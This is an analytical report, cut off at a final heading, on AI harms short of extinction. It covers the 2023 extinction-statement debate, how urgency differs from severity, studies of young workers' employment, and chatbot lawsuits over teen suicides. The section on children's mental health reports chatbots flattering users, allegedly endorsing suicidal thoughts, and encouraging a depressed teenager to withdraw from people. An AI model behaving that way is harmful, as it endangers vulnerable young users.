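# AI harms short of extinction: jobs, children's mental health, disinformation, concentrated power and climate, and whether they share a root cause

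## Five kinds of harm and the dispute about them

Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) blame it for at least five kinds of harm short of human extinction: lost jobs, damage to children's mental health, disinformation, the concentration of power in a few companies and governments, and emissions that warm the climate. Some of these critics think all five have one root cause, usually the pressure on AI companies to win users and revenue before their rivals do. Since 2023, the critics have also argued with some researchers and company heads who warn that AI could end humanity. The critics say these warnings draw attention away from people AI is already hurting.

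### One case of each

In February 2026 Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, announced it would lay off more than 4,000 of its more than 10,000 employees. Its chief executive told shareholders in a letter that a much smaller team with AI tools could do more and do it better (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*). Block's shares rose more than a fifth before the market opened the next day.

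The case about children's mental health is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide. In August 2025 his family sued OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported the family's claim that he had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and that over months and thousands of exchanges it became his "closest confidant".

Disinformation can cause harm within minutes. In May 2023 a fake AI image of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly pushed markets down. The story ran alongside AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*.

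In one example of concentrated power, the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and demanded large repayments. Brauner and Chan (2023) note in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the agency relied on risk profiles made with AI systems, and that people who depend on welfare have had little say in how it is automated.

AI's harm to the climate has no single victim or date. The closest thing to a specific case is the data centre, a building full of computer chips that uses electricity day and night, some of it from power stations that burn gas or coal. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) describes mass opposition to data centres and a growing consensus across political camps against AI's existing harms. This opposition shows that people are angry, but it doesn't measure how much carbon data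 centres emit.

### The extinction statement and its critics

The dispute began shortly before the sentence that made it famous. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, replied on Twitter that the letter fed the hype around AI and that the harms had never been about "too powerful A.I." (Fortune, 2023). She pointed instead to concentrated power and damage to the information and natural environments. Bender had co-written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to generate more. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, she and her co-authors wrote that the harms "are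 real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two Oxford professors, made a similar plea in mid-May.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, according to Goudarzi (2023). The signatories listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed.

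The organisers did not deny that AI was already doing damage. In a preamble quoted in part in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they acknowledged "important and urgent risks" that people were already discussing, and said they wanted to make it easier to speak about the most severe ones. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, listed misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks. The charge of distraction is therefore about the sentence's effect on readers and lawmakers, and someone can agree with every word of the sentence and still think the charge is right.

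Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) published the most careful version of the objection the same day, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They granted that the risk of a runaway AI might have risen, but denied that it belonged among global priorities, because other AI risks were as important and "much more urgent". Much of their argument was about timing. They supposed that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. Existing systems, they argued, were already causing concentrated harm that governments could reduce at once. They added that industry leaders who believed the danger was imminent should shut down their data centres. They also distrusted the executives who signed, because these executives were well placed to gain wealth and power from AI and the rules they proposed would strengthen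 their position.

Alex Hanna, a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Bender pressed the point about lawmakers in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, accusing corporate laboratories of steering regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. Their claim that language models cannot reason has become harder to defend, but the arrests and wage theft do not depend on it. Leading systems have since reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) record in the second *International AI Safety Report*.

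Defenders of the statement had two replies. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, thought it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. People surely can, but it is less obvious that a parliament with a crowded calendar or a newspaper with one front page can, and researchers have since run experiments on whether concern about one risk crowds out concern about another. Brauner and Chan, who had helped to collect the signatures, argued instead that present harms and extinction risk have common root causes. Some critics reached a similar conclusion. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema, argues that work on present concerns would also counter the longer-term ones.

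Three years later the two camps still disagree. A 2025 commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute, argued that policymakers should give most of their time to the more urgent risks but still understand the existential one. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown in AI development because they feared the tools would become too powerful too soon. Their call casts some doubt on the guess that signatories thought the danger remote. Lennard answers that such talk is convenient for the companies whether or not the executives believe it. Marcus (2026) goes further in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, arguing that the constant focus on the end of the world has made AI's real harms worse.

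### Harm, risk and external cost

A harm is a loss that somebody suffers, such as the loss of a job, health, money or life. Bengio and colleagues define a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice is a hazard. If a user follows the advice and falls ill, the illness is a harm. The risk depends on how likely the illness is and how severe it would be.

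The simplest way to combine a harm's probability and its severity is to multiply them. A one-in-ten chance of 1,000 deaths comes to 100 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths comes to 1,000. Price and Connelly apply this reasoning through a rule from safety practice that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. But multiplying requires a probability, and an unprecedented event has no track record from which to estimate one.

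An everyday harm is one that AI already causes, or that people expect it to cause without any catastrophe. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, define catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars of loss, with a looser standard for damage to things like democracy. They warn that the two thresholds may not be equivalent, and 100 billion dollars spread over a million deaths is indeed only 100,000 dollars a life. Under this definition, everyday harms can add up to a catastrophic one even if nobody dies. If two million workers each lost 50,000 dollars in earnings, for example, the total would reach the financial threshold.

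Existential risk, which is narrower than catastrophic risk, is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed a billion people would be catastrophic but not existential if humanity recovered. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* objects to talk of disaster based on this kind of definition.

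In economics, an external cost is a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it and profit from it. Suppose a factory empties its waste into a river, and a fishing village downstream loses 500,000 dollars a year in catch. A filter would prevent this loss and cost the factory 200,000 dollars a year. The factory and the village together would be 300,000 dollars a year better off with the filter, but the owner would be 200,000 dollars worse off, and so does not buy one. Even a conscientious owner has reason to hesitate, because a competitor without a filter can sell at a lower price.

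Something similar may be true of AI, where those best able to prevent the damage are mostly not the ones who would bear it. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts, who judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI's risks, and developers, governments and standards bodies the most responsible for addressing them.

### What "urgent" adds to "severe"

Severity is the size of a loss. Urgency is how much more the world loses by acting later, which depends on how large the harm is now, whether it is growing, and whether anyone can undo it.

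The two can give opposite rankings. One hypothetical harm does 100 units of damage every year, never grows, and stops as soon as somebody acts, so a one-year delay adds 100 units. Another does 10 units of damage this year and doubles every year, and action can only freeze it at the level it has reached. Over twenty years, this second harm does 200 units of damage if action is immediate and 390 if it comes a year later. The delay adds 190 units, nearly twice as much as for the first harm, which began ten times larger. A three-year delay adds 1,230 units for the second harm and 300 for the first.

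The two camps mean different things by urgency. For Lazar and colleagues, a risk is urgent because the damage is under way and governments can reduce it now. Bengio judges urgency by the time left to prepare. He told New Humanist that the world had decades to respond to climate change but may not have as long with AI. In his view, a harm that has not yet happened can be more urgent if the defences take years to build and the damage would be permanent.

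Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early on thin evidence, but may leave people exposed to harm while they wait for conclusive data.

### Kinds of evidence

A documented case can establish that something happened, and sometimes how, but not how often such things happen or what would have happened without AI. Block did cut the jobs, but the stated reason comes from its chief executive, and Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) gives a competing explanation, that companies attribute ordinary cost-cutting to AI. In the Raine case, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) summarises its lawyers' reply that the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times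 and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it.

A large number of reported cases is weaker evidence of harm than one might expect. On 14 October 2026 eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had made unfounded safety claims to parents. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight suits share the same counsel and contain large identical passages, so they are hardly eight independent sets of allegations. Bengio and colleagues report a similar problem with the evidence on AI-made scams, blackmail and sexual images. Many incidents are documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or serious they are.

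A descriptive trend is a pattern in figures over time or across groups. It can show that two things are correlated and how widespread the pattern is, but not which one causes the other. If the teenagers who talk to chatbots most are also the loneliest, the chatbots may have made them lonely, or lonely teenagers may have turned to chatbots for company.

A controlled experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning who uses the AI system, so that a later difference between the groups, if too large to be luck, comes from the system. But it cannot show that the effect holds outside the study. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments AI-written content can influence people as effectively as human-written content. Participants in such studies, unlike voters scrolling through their phones, have usually agreed to read the message.

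When researchers cannot run an experiment, they may estimate a causal effect from real-world data. For example, they might compare young workers in occupations with high exposure to AI, where current systems could do or speed up a large share of the tasks, with similar workers in low-exposure occupations, before and after chatbots arrived. This method can measure an effect at its true scale, but it relies on an assumption it cannot prove, that the two groups would have fared alike without AI.

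Experts can judge events that have not happened yet. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method over three rounds. Experts gave ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their ratings. The results show what informed people believe, not whether they are right, and the researchers describe their percentages as a summary of belief rather than real-world frequencies. The same caution applies to a forecasting tournament they cite, whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent.

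### Three separate questions

Much of the dispute mixes three separate questions: how the harms compare, whether they share a cause, and what policy should put first. An analogy is smoking, which contributes to lung cancer, heart disease and house fires. Knowing that they share this cause doesn't show which of them kills the most people, and a fire brigade may still save more lives with smoke alarms than by persuading people to quit.

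Lazar and colleagues argue that present harms should come first because they are more urgent. This conclusion also requires that effort spent on those harms would reduce them, and they argue for that too. Brauner and Chan argue that the harms share a cause and so call for a shared programme, which assumes that somebody can weaken the cause without unacceptable sacrifices. Comparing how bad two harms are doesn't show whether they share a cause, since they can be equally bad for unrelated reasons. A government that has ranked all five harms correctly might still start with a moderately serious one that it knows how to stop, while funding research on a worse one that it doesn't.

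## Jobs: who is not being hired, and whether AI is the reason

Layoffs like those at Block are one way AI can cost workers money. An employer can also leave a vacancy unfilled, or never open it, so that somebody misses out on a job without knowing it might have existed. Pay can fall in the job itself, or people who cannot get that job can settle for one that pays less. Workers can also receive a smaller share of the economy's income even if nobody loses a job or takes a pay cut. For example, if a firm's income rises from 100 million to 120 million dollars while its wage bill stays at 60 million, labour's share falls from 60 to 50 per cent.

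Most of the evidence that AI is hurting workers concerns jobs that employers never open. Unlike layoffs, these may not make the news or push up unemployment.

### A gap among workers aged 22 to 25

The best-known evidence comes from the payroll records of ADP, which handles wages for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups using a score of exposure to language models, then compared how employment in each group had changed, by age band, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

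Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Relative to the other three, employment in the most exposed groups therefore fell by 19 per cent (89 against 110, with both starting at 100). This is the study's headline figure, up from 15 per cent in the data to July 2025. Older workers show no such gap. Among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups rose by about 10 per cent. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, against 6 per cent for the whole sample. The economists therefore find no sign that AI is displacing workers across the economy.

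The gap came from slower hiring rather than from firms dismissing young people. Young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, by at least as much as those in the least exposed occupations.

The economists also looked at how people use AI in each occupation, based on data from Anthropic. The company classifies conversations with its chatbot Claude by whether the user hands a task over (automating use) or works on it with the chatbot (complementing use). Employment of young workers fell where automating use was common. In occupations one standard deviation higher on that measure, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 grew about 10 percentage points less. The association weakened steadily with age and nearly vanished above 50. Complementing use was not associated with such a decline, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster where it was more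 common. One possible reason for the age difference is that language models are good at what textbooks and manuals contain, which is most of what a new graduate brings to a job, and worse at what people learn from years of practice.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call all this descriptive and do not claim that AI caused it. Their first caution is that exposed occupations employ far more graduates than the others do, so anything that hurt graduates after 2022 would look like an effect of AI. When they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9, and the smaller figure is only weakly significant. The 18-point estimate is better if graduates did worse because AI replaces what people learn in school, and the 9-point estimate is better if the cause was something else, such as lost learning during the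 pandemic.

The gap between the exposed and unexposed groups had also widened and narrowed before ChatGPT existed, which weakens the assumption that they would otherwise have fared alike. The ADP data also cover only the company's clients, not the whole country. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was about 2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services but differ for education, health care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights its survey. So the gap looks real in office work, but the 19 per cent figure can't be applied to all young Americans.

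### Why graduate unemployment has not jumped

If so many young people cannot get the jobs they trained for, we would expect more of them to be unemployed. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for this in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They focused on June, July and August, when new graduates look for work and the group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

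Unemployment among young graduates did not spike in the summer of 2026 compared with the four previous summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but have not searched in the past four weeks, so Fairlie and Wu also calculated a rate that includes these "sidelined unemployed". That rate was almost two percentage points higher, but it did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

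An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Of 1,000 young people, 500 work in exposed occupations, 450 work in other occupations, and 50 are unemployed. A few years later the numbers are 450, 500 and 50. Exposed employment has fallen by 10 per cent and other employment has grown by 11 per cent, so the gap is a 19 per cent fall in exposed employment relative to other employment. Unemployment is still 5 per cent. Only 50 people in 1,000 have ended up in other occupations instead of exposed ones. The gap can't be used to count lost jobs because it includes each of them twice, as a loss to the exposed group and a gain to the other.

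The two studies differ in other ways. The ADP sample includes young workers without degrees. A household survey interviews few people in any one age group and occupation, so it can miss a modest change. Three of the four summers in Fairlie and Wu's baseline came after ChatGPT's release, so the baseline already includes part of any damage that had built up by 2024 or 2025. Their test is therefore best at detecting a sudden jump in 2026.

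There is direct evidence that some graduates did end up in other kinds of work. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from economists affiliated with the US Census Bureau, ranks college majors by exposure to AI and uses administrative records to track graduates' earnings. For the most exposed majors, the chance of being in work soon after graduation fell by five percentage points from its level before ChatGPT. Initial earnings fell by 13 per cent, about as much as for people who graduate into a large recession. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) attributes roughly half of the loss in earnings to lower pay within the sectors that usually hire these graduates, and the rest to a shift towards low-wage sectors such as restaurants and retail. The unemployment rate does not capture this shift, because graduates who work in those sectors count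 as employed.

This may also explain why Brynjolfsson and colleagues found hardly any effect on pay. They observe the base salaries, without bonuses or overtime, of people who hold a given job, while the Census economists also follow graduates who never got that job. The losses shrink as graduates gain experience but remain substantial for the most exposed majors, and the data do not yet cover enough years to show whether these graduates recover.

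### Missing jobs and announced layoffs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that tries to count the jobs employers never created. The report extends the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in American white-collar employment to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs. Actual employment is about 31.9 million, a gap of 1.5 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

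The report's explanation, which fits the ADP data, is that employers never hired these workers, rather than dismissing them. But the figure is a weak measure of AI's effect. It includes everything that has held back office work since 2019, and its size depends on assuming that growth would have continued in a straight line. The report itself lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible contributors.

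Layoffs that companies attribute to AI seem to be more direct evidence, since employers presumably know why they cut jobs, but employers also have reasons to prefer some explanations to others. A chief executive who hired too many people in 2021 would rather tell shareholders that the company is becoming more efficient than admit the mistake, and Block's share price shows that investors can welcome layoffs explained that way. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review of the evidence from Stanford's economic policy institute, concludes that some narrow layoffs may follow from automation, while others seem to come from over-hiring in the pandemic or from wanting to free cash to invest in AI. When a company cuts staff to fund AI investment, people lose their jobs because of AI even though it isn't doing their work.

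The effect looks small in surveys of firms in general. SIEPR cites Census data in which only 5 per cent of firms report that AI has changed their employment, with as many gains as losses. Announcements can also understate the harm, because companies don't publicise decisions not to recruit trainees. Human resources executives told researchers they see AI's influence mostly in merged roles and avoided hiring.

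### The same test in Norway

Norway is a good place to check the American result because every employer reports every job to the state each month. Norwegian workers were also the most likely in Europe to use generative AI on the job in 2025, with 35 per cent doing so, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers* (2026).

*Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) uses these records for the whole private sector up to February 2026, with the same kind of exposure score as the American study. It finds the American pattern among software developers, with employment falling rapidly for those aged 21 to 30 while rising for several older groups. The pattern is milder among young customer service agents, and it disappears when all occupations are ranked by exposure. After ChatGPT's release, employment of young workers did about as well in the most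 exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth. The estimated difference was plus 2 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly 4 points.

This result suggests that generalising from a few striking occupations can mislead, but it does not prove that AI had no effect in Norway. Before ChatGPT, the gap between the two groups had already moved by 11 per cent or more in every age band, so ordinary variation could hide a moderate effect. Norwegian law also protects employees strongly, and the age band is wider than the American one. When Hernæs and Kostøl ranked occupations by automating use instead, the youngest workers in the top group did fall behind from late 2025, though not significantly.

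Results from other Nordic studies are mixed. Researchers who repeated the American design in Sweden found a drop of 5.5 per cent for the youngest workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations, and attributed part of it to higher interest rates. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records. They ruled out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's release. The records end in December 2024, before AI systems could carry out long tasks on their own.

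### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

The timing of the decline in junior hiring suggests that AI is not the only cause. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) quotes David Deming, a Harvard economist, who dates the decline to about six months before ChatGPT's release. For a good while after the release, chatbots could not do much of a junior employee's job.

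The US Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, and employers usually hire less when borrowing costs more. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for this sensitivity, their estimate barely changed, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Their measure of sensitivity, though, predates 2020 and works best for industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies.

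Over-hiring during the pandemic explains more. Among young workers, the most exposed occupations had gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the pandemic gain. The remaining 17 are harder to explain as a correction, and the gap also persists when the economists exclude technology firms and computer occupations. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, still thinks the correction in technology hiring is part of the explanation for the Census result, which is plausible because computer science is among the most exposed majors.

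Deming's own suggested explanation is remote work. Beginners learn by sitting next to people who know the job, so a company whose staff work from home gets less out of hiring them. An analysis by the New York Fed, which OPB also reports, found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. Fairlie and Wu also found some link with remote work. In the ADP data, allowing for remote work only narrows the gap from 18 points to 15, and young workers have lost ground even in exposed jobs that people do on site, such as bank teller and receptionist. But researchers who used online professional profiles and job advertisements found that remote work accounted for much more.

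A general slowdown could also explain the weak hiring. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI) in Washington, notes that unemployment has also risen for young people without degrees, and concludes that AI is unlikely to be driving the weakness. This argument is weaker than it looks, because graduates who fall back on jobs in shops and restaurants compete with people who have no degree.

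None of these rival explanations would lead us to expect larger losses where AI is used to automate work and smaller losses among older workers, which is the best reason to think AI plays a part. SIEPR notes that in an earlier version of the ADP study, once the economists added controls, the decline among young workers became notable only in 2024, when more firms used AI and the models had improved. Smith (2026), in the Dallas Fed analysis *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, also interprets the evidence as a fall in demand for work that AI does more efficiently. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, especially software and customer service, and more since 2024 than before. But the education result alone could halve the ADP estimate, and all of these studies are consistent with AI causing a third of the gap.

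### What workers gain

AI also helps workers, and in experiments it has often helped beginners most. SIEPR describes a call centre where an AI assistant raised the number of problems staff solved per hour by 15 per cent overall and by 30 per cent among the least experienced and least skilled. In one trial, programmers with an AI coding tool finished a task 56 per cent faster. But less skilled entrepreneurs in Kenya earned less with an AI assistant than without one, because they followed generic advice that did not suit their business.

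If AI lets each novice handle 30 per cent more calls and the number of calls stays the same, the firm needs fewer novices. Whether novices gain depends on whether customers want more of the service once it becomes cheaper, and on who keeps the savings. The Danish workers reported being more productive, but their earnings did not visibly rise. FII Institute's *Early U.S. Evidence of AI Impacts on Jobs in the College-Educated Workforce* (2026), from an investors' institute, reports the same combination in the United States and argues that it reinforces a long-standing shift of income from labour to capital. That shift began well before chatbots, so a further fall in labour's share would not by itself show how much AI had contributed.

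A company that stops training juniors saves their wages this year, but other employers in the industry also lose senior staff they might later have hired. This external cost would take a decade to show.

### What data would settle the question

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that checking whether their results generalise would ideally require frequent records of every job in the economy, including each worker's age and occupation. Norway nearly has such records for employees, but the United States does not. These records would settle whether ADP's clients are typical, but they would not identify the cause, as the Norwegian results show.

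For that, researchers would need to know which firms adopted AI, when, and for which tasks, and to link this to whom the firms hired. ADP's data do not allow this because the firms are anonymous. Even with linked data, simply comparing firms that adopted AI with those that did not would mislead. SIEPR cites a study in which employment grew by 10 per cent in the two years after firms adopted AI, but growing firms may be the ones that can afford it. The clearest evidence would come from large employers that introduced AI in some offices before others, ideally in random order, while researchers tracked hiring as well as output. Researchers would also have to follow the applicants those offices turned away, since an applicant who finds an equally good job elsewhere has lost little.

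Later data will also help distinguish these explanations. If high interest rates or over-hiring caused the gap, it should narrow as their effects fade. If remote work is the cause, on-site jobs should recover first. If AI is the cause, the gap should keep widening as the models improve, and it should begin to reach workers in their thirties.

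## Children's mental health: chatbot use, reported cases and measured effects

Adam Raine's family says ChatGPT became his closest confidant in the months before he died. To judge how chatbots affect young people in general, we also need to know how many confide in one and what happens to most of those who do. More use doesn't necessarily mean more harm, and a chatbot could slightly help most teenagers while badly hurting a few.

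### How many young people ask chatbots for help

McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), and found that 19.2 per cent had used a chatbot for mental health advice. The share was 13.1 per cent in a similar survey a year earlier, according to the research institute RAND's announcement of the study, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). RAND estimates that the new figure represents 8.2 million young people. About the same share, 19.8 per cent, had received counselling from a professional.

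"Mental health advice" here means any advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, so it includes both a 13-year-old who asked how to calm down before an exam and one who is suicidal. Some 43 per cent of users asked for such advice at least monthly, which is about 8 per cent of the whole age group. Of all users, 63 per cent had told nobody. Some 92 per cent found the advice somewhat or very helpful, though RAND's researchers warn that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter people rather than the quality of the advice.

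The figure for children alone is lower. The odds of having asked a chatbot were 3.65 times as high at ages 18 to 21 as at 12 to 14, about twice as high for girls and women as for boys and men, and nearly twice as high for young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health as for those who had not. These comparisons are rough because they rest on only about 190 users. The true ratio for age could be anywhere from 2 to nearly 7.

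In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, 64 per cent had used a chatbot and more than a quarter used one daily, according to Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*. Strong attachment seems to be much rarer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, cites OpenAI's finding that about 0.15 per cent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That figure covers users of all ages, so the rate among teenagers could be quite different.

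### The lawsuits and Character.AI's bankruptcy

The Raines' suit claims wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Other suits followed, and in February 2026 a San Francisco court ordered twelve cases against OpenAI to proceed together. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

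Most of those who died in the early suits were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes the eight cases discussed in the plaintiffs' motion. Five involve deaths, and two of the dead were minors, 16-year-old Raine and a 17-year-old named Lacey. In October 2026 the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who had died that April, also sued. By December the coordinated group had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

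A central legal question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from that rule. The families argue that ChatGPT is defective because OpenAI designed it to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that at the start of December, the families still didn't know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

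State attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, after Florida brought a similar suit in June. Bernard and Hendrix point out that nine state courts will therefore consider many of the same claims in parallel. The states challenge the company's safety claims and accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. A state could prove either charge without showing that a chatbot caused any particular death.

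Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, drew the other large group of claims. Several families said their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it, and the company reached a mediated settlement with one family, according to WTKS's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026). The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

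Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that the service still had more than 20 million monthly users and that any sale would have to deal with child safety and privacy. Their notice is quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In December the company announced that a bidder had won its platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. None of this shows whether the chatbots caused the deaths. Companies often settle to avoid an expensive and embarrassing trial, and a settlement ends a suit before any court has decided the cause.

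### Why a count of deaths cannot establish the cause

Suppose, as a round number, that 10 in every 100,000 Americans aged 12 to 21 die by suicide each year. We would then expect 820 suicides a year among the 8.2 million who have asked a chatbot for mental health advice, even if chatbots had no effect. If frequent users are at no greater risk than others, about 350 of those who died would have been asking for advice at least monthly. Many of their families would find distressing chatbot conversations, so dozens of such discoveries a year would be unsurprising even if chatbots were harmless.

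Suppose that chatbots raise the risk by 5 per cent. That would mean 41 more deaths a year, but chance alone can move a count of this size by 50 or more from one year to the next, so the total would not reveal the effect. If chatbots instead lowered the risk by 5 per cent, 41 young people who would otherwise have died would survive each year. Nobody could identify them, and their families would have no reason to contact a lawyer or a journalist, so a list of known cases can only count against chatbots.

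Comparing users with non-users would be of limited help. Even if researchers found 1,640 deaths among the 8.2 million, twice the expected number, the reason might be that young people already at high risk are more likely to ask a chatbot for help. McBain and colleagues' finding about doctors suggests that this is at least partly true. A fair comparison would need young people who were equally distressed before any of them began to use a chatbot.

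### What conversation logs and company records can add

Conversation logs show the order of events in each case, which a count of deaths does not. They can establish whether the teenager or the chatbot first brought up suicide, whether the chatbot urged the teenager to talk to somebody, and whether its replies became worse as the conversations grew longer. Even if ChatGPT told Adam Raine to seek help as often as OpenAI's lawyers say, its other replies could still have done him great harm, and a court would need the full record to weigh the two. Even with that record, the court would have to judge what he would have done without the chatbot.

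Company records can show what the company knew and what it could have done differently. The Raines' suit alleges that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Internal messages and test results could confirm or refute that claim.

Records could also supply an experiment larger than any university could afford, because software companies often give a new version to some users and keep others on the old one. If OpenAI randomly assigned a million weekly users to each version, a rate of 0.15 per cent would mean that about 1,500 people in each group showed signs of strong attachment. A new version that raised this share by a tenth would add 150 people, more than chance would usually produce.

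Chat logs would be a useful check on surveys too. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reviews a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7 per cent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0 per cent said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Since just over 60 per cent had used conversational chatbots, each figure would amount to roughly one user in five. Rates this high deserve some suspicion, because teenagers may count role-play or a clumsy answer as encouragement.

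In another study in the review, however, 90 per cent of the companion and emotional-support chatbots endorsed a depressed adolescent's plan to withdraw from people and talk only to AI companions. The study shows a hazard but does not measure how often it harms real teenagers. Nagata and colleagues conclude that current evidence does not point to AI directly causing suicidal thoughts or behaviour in adolescents.

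### A chatbot that talks like a best friend

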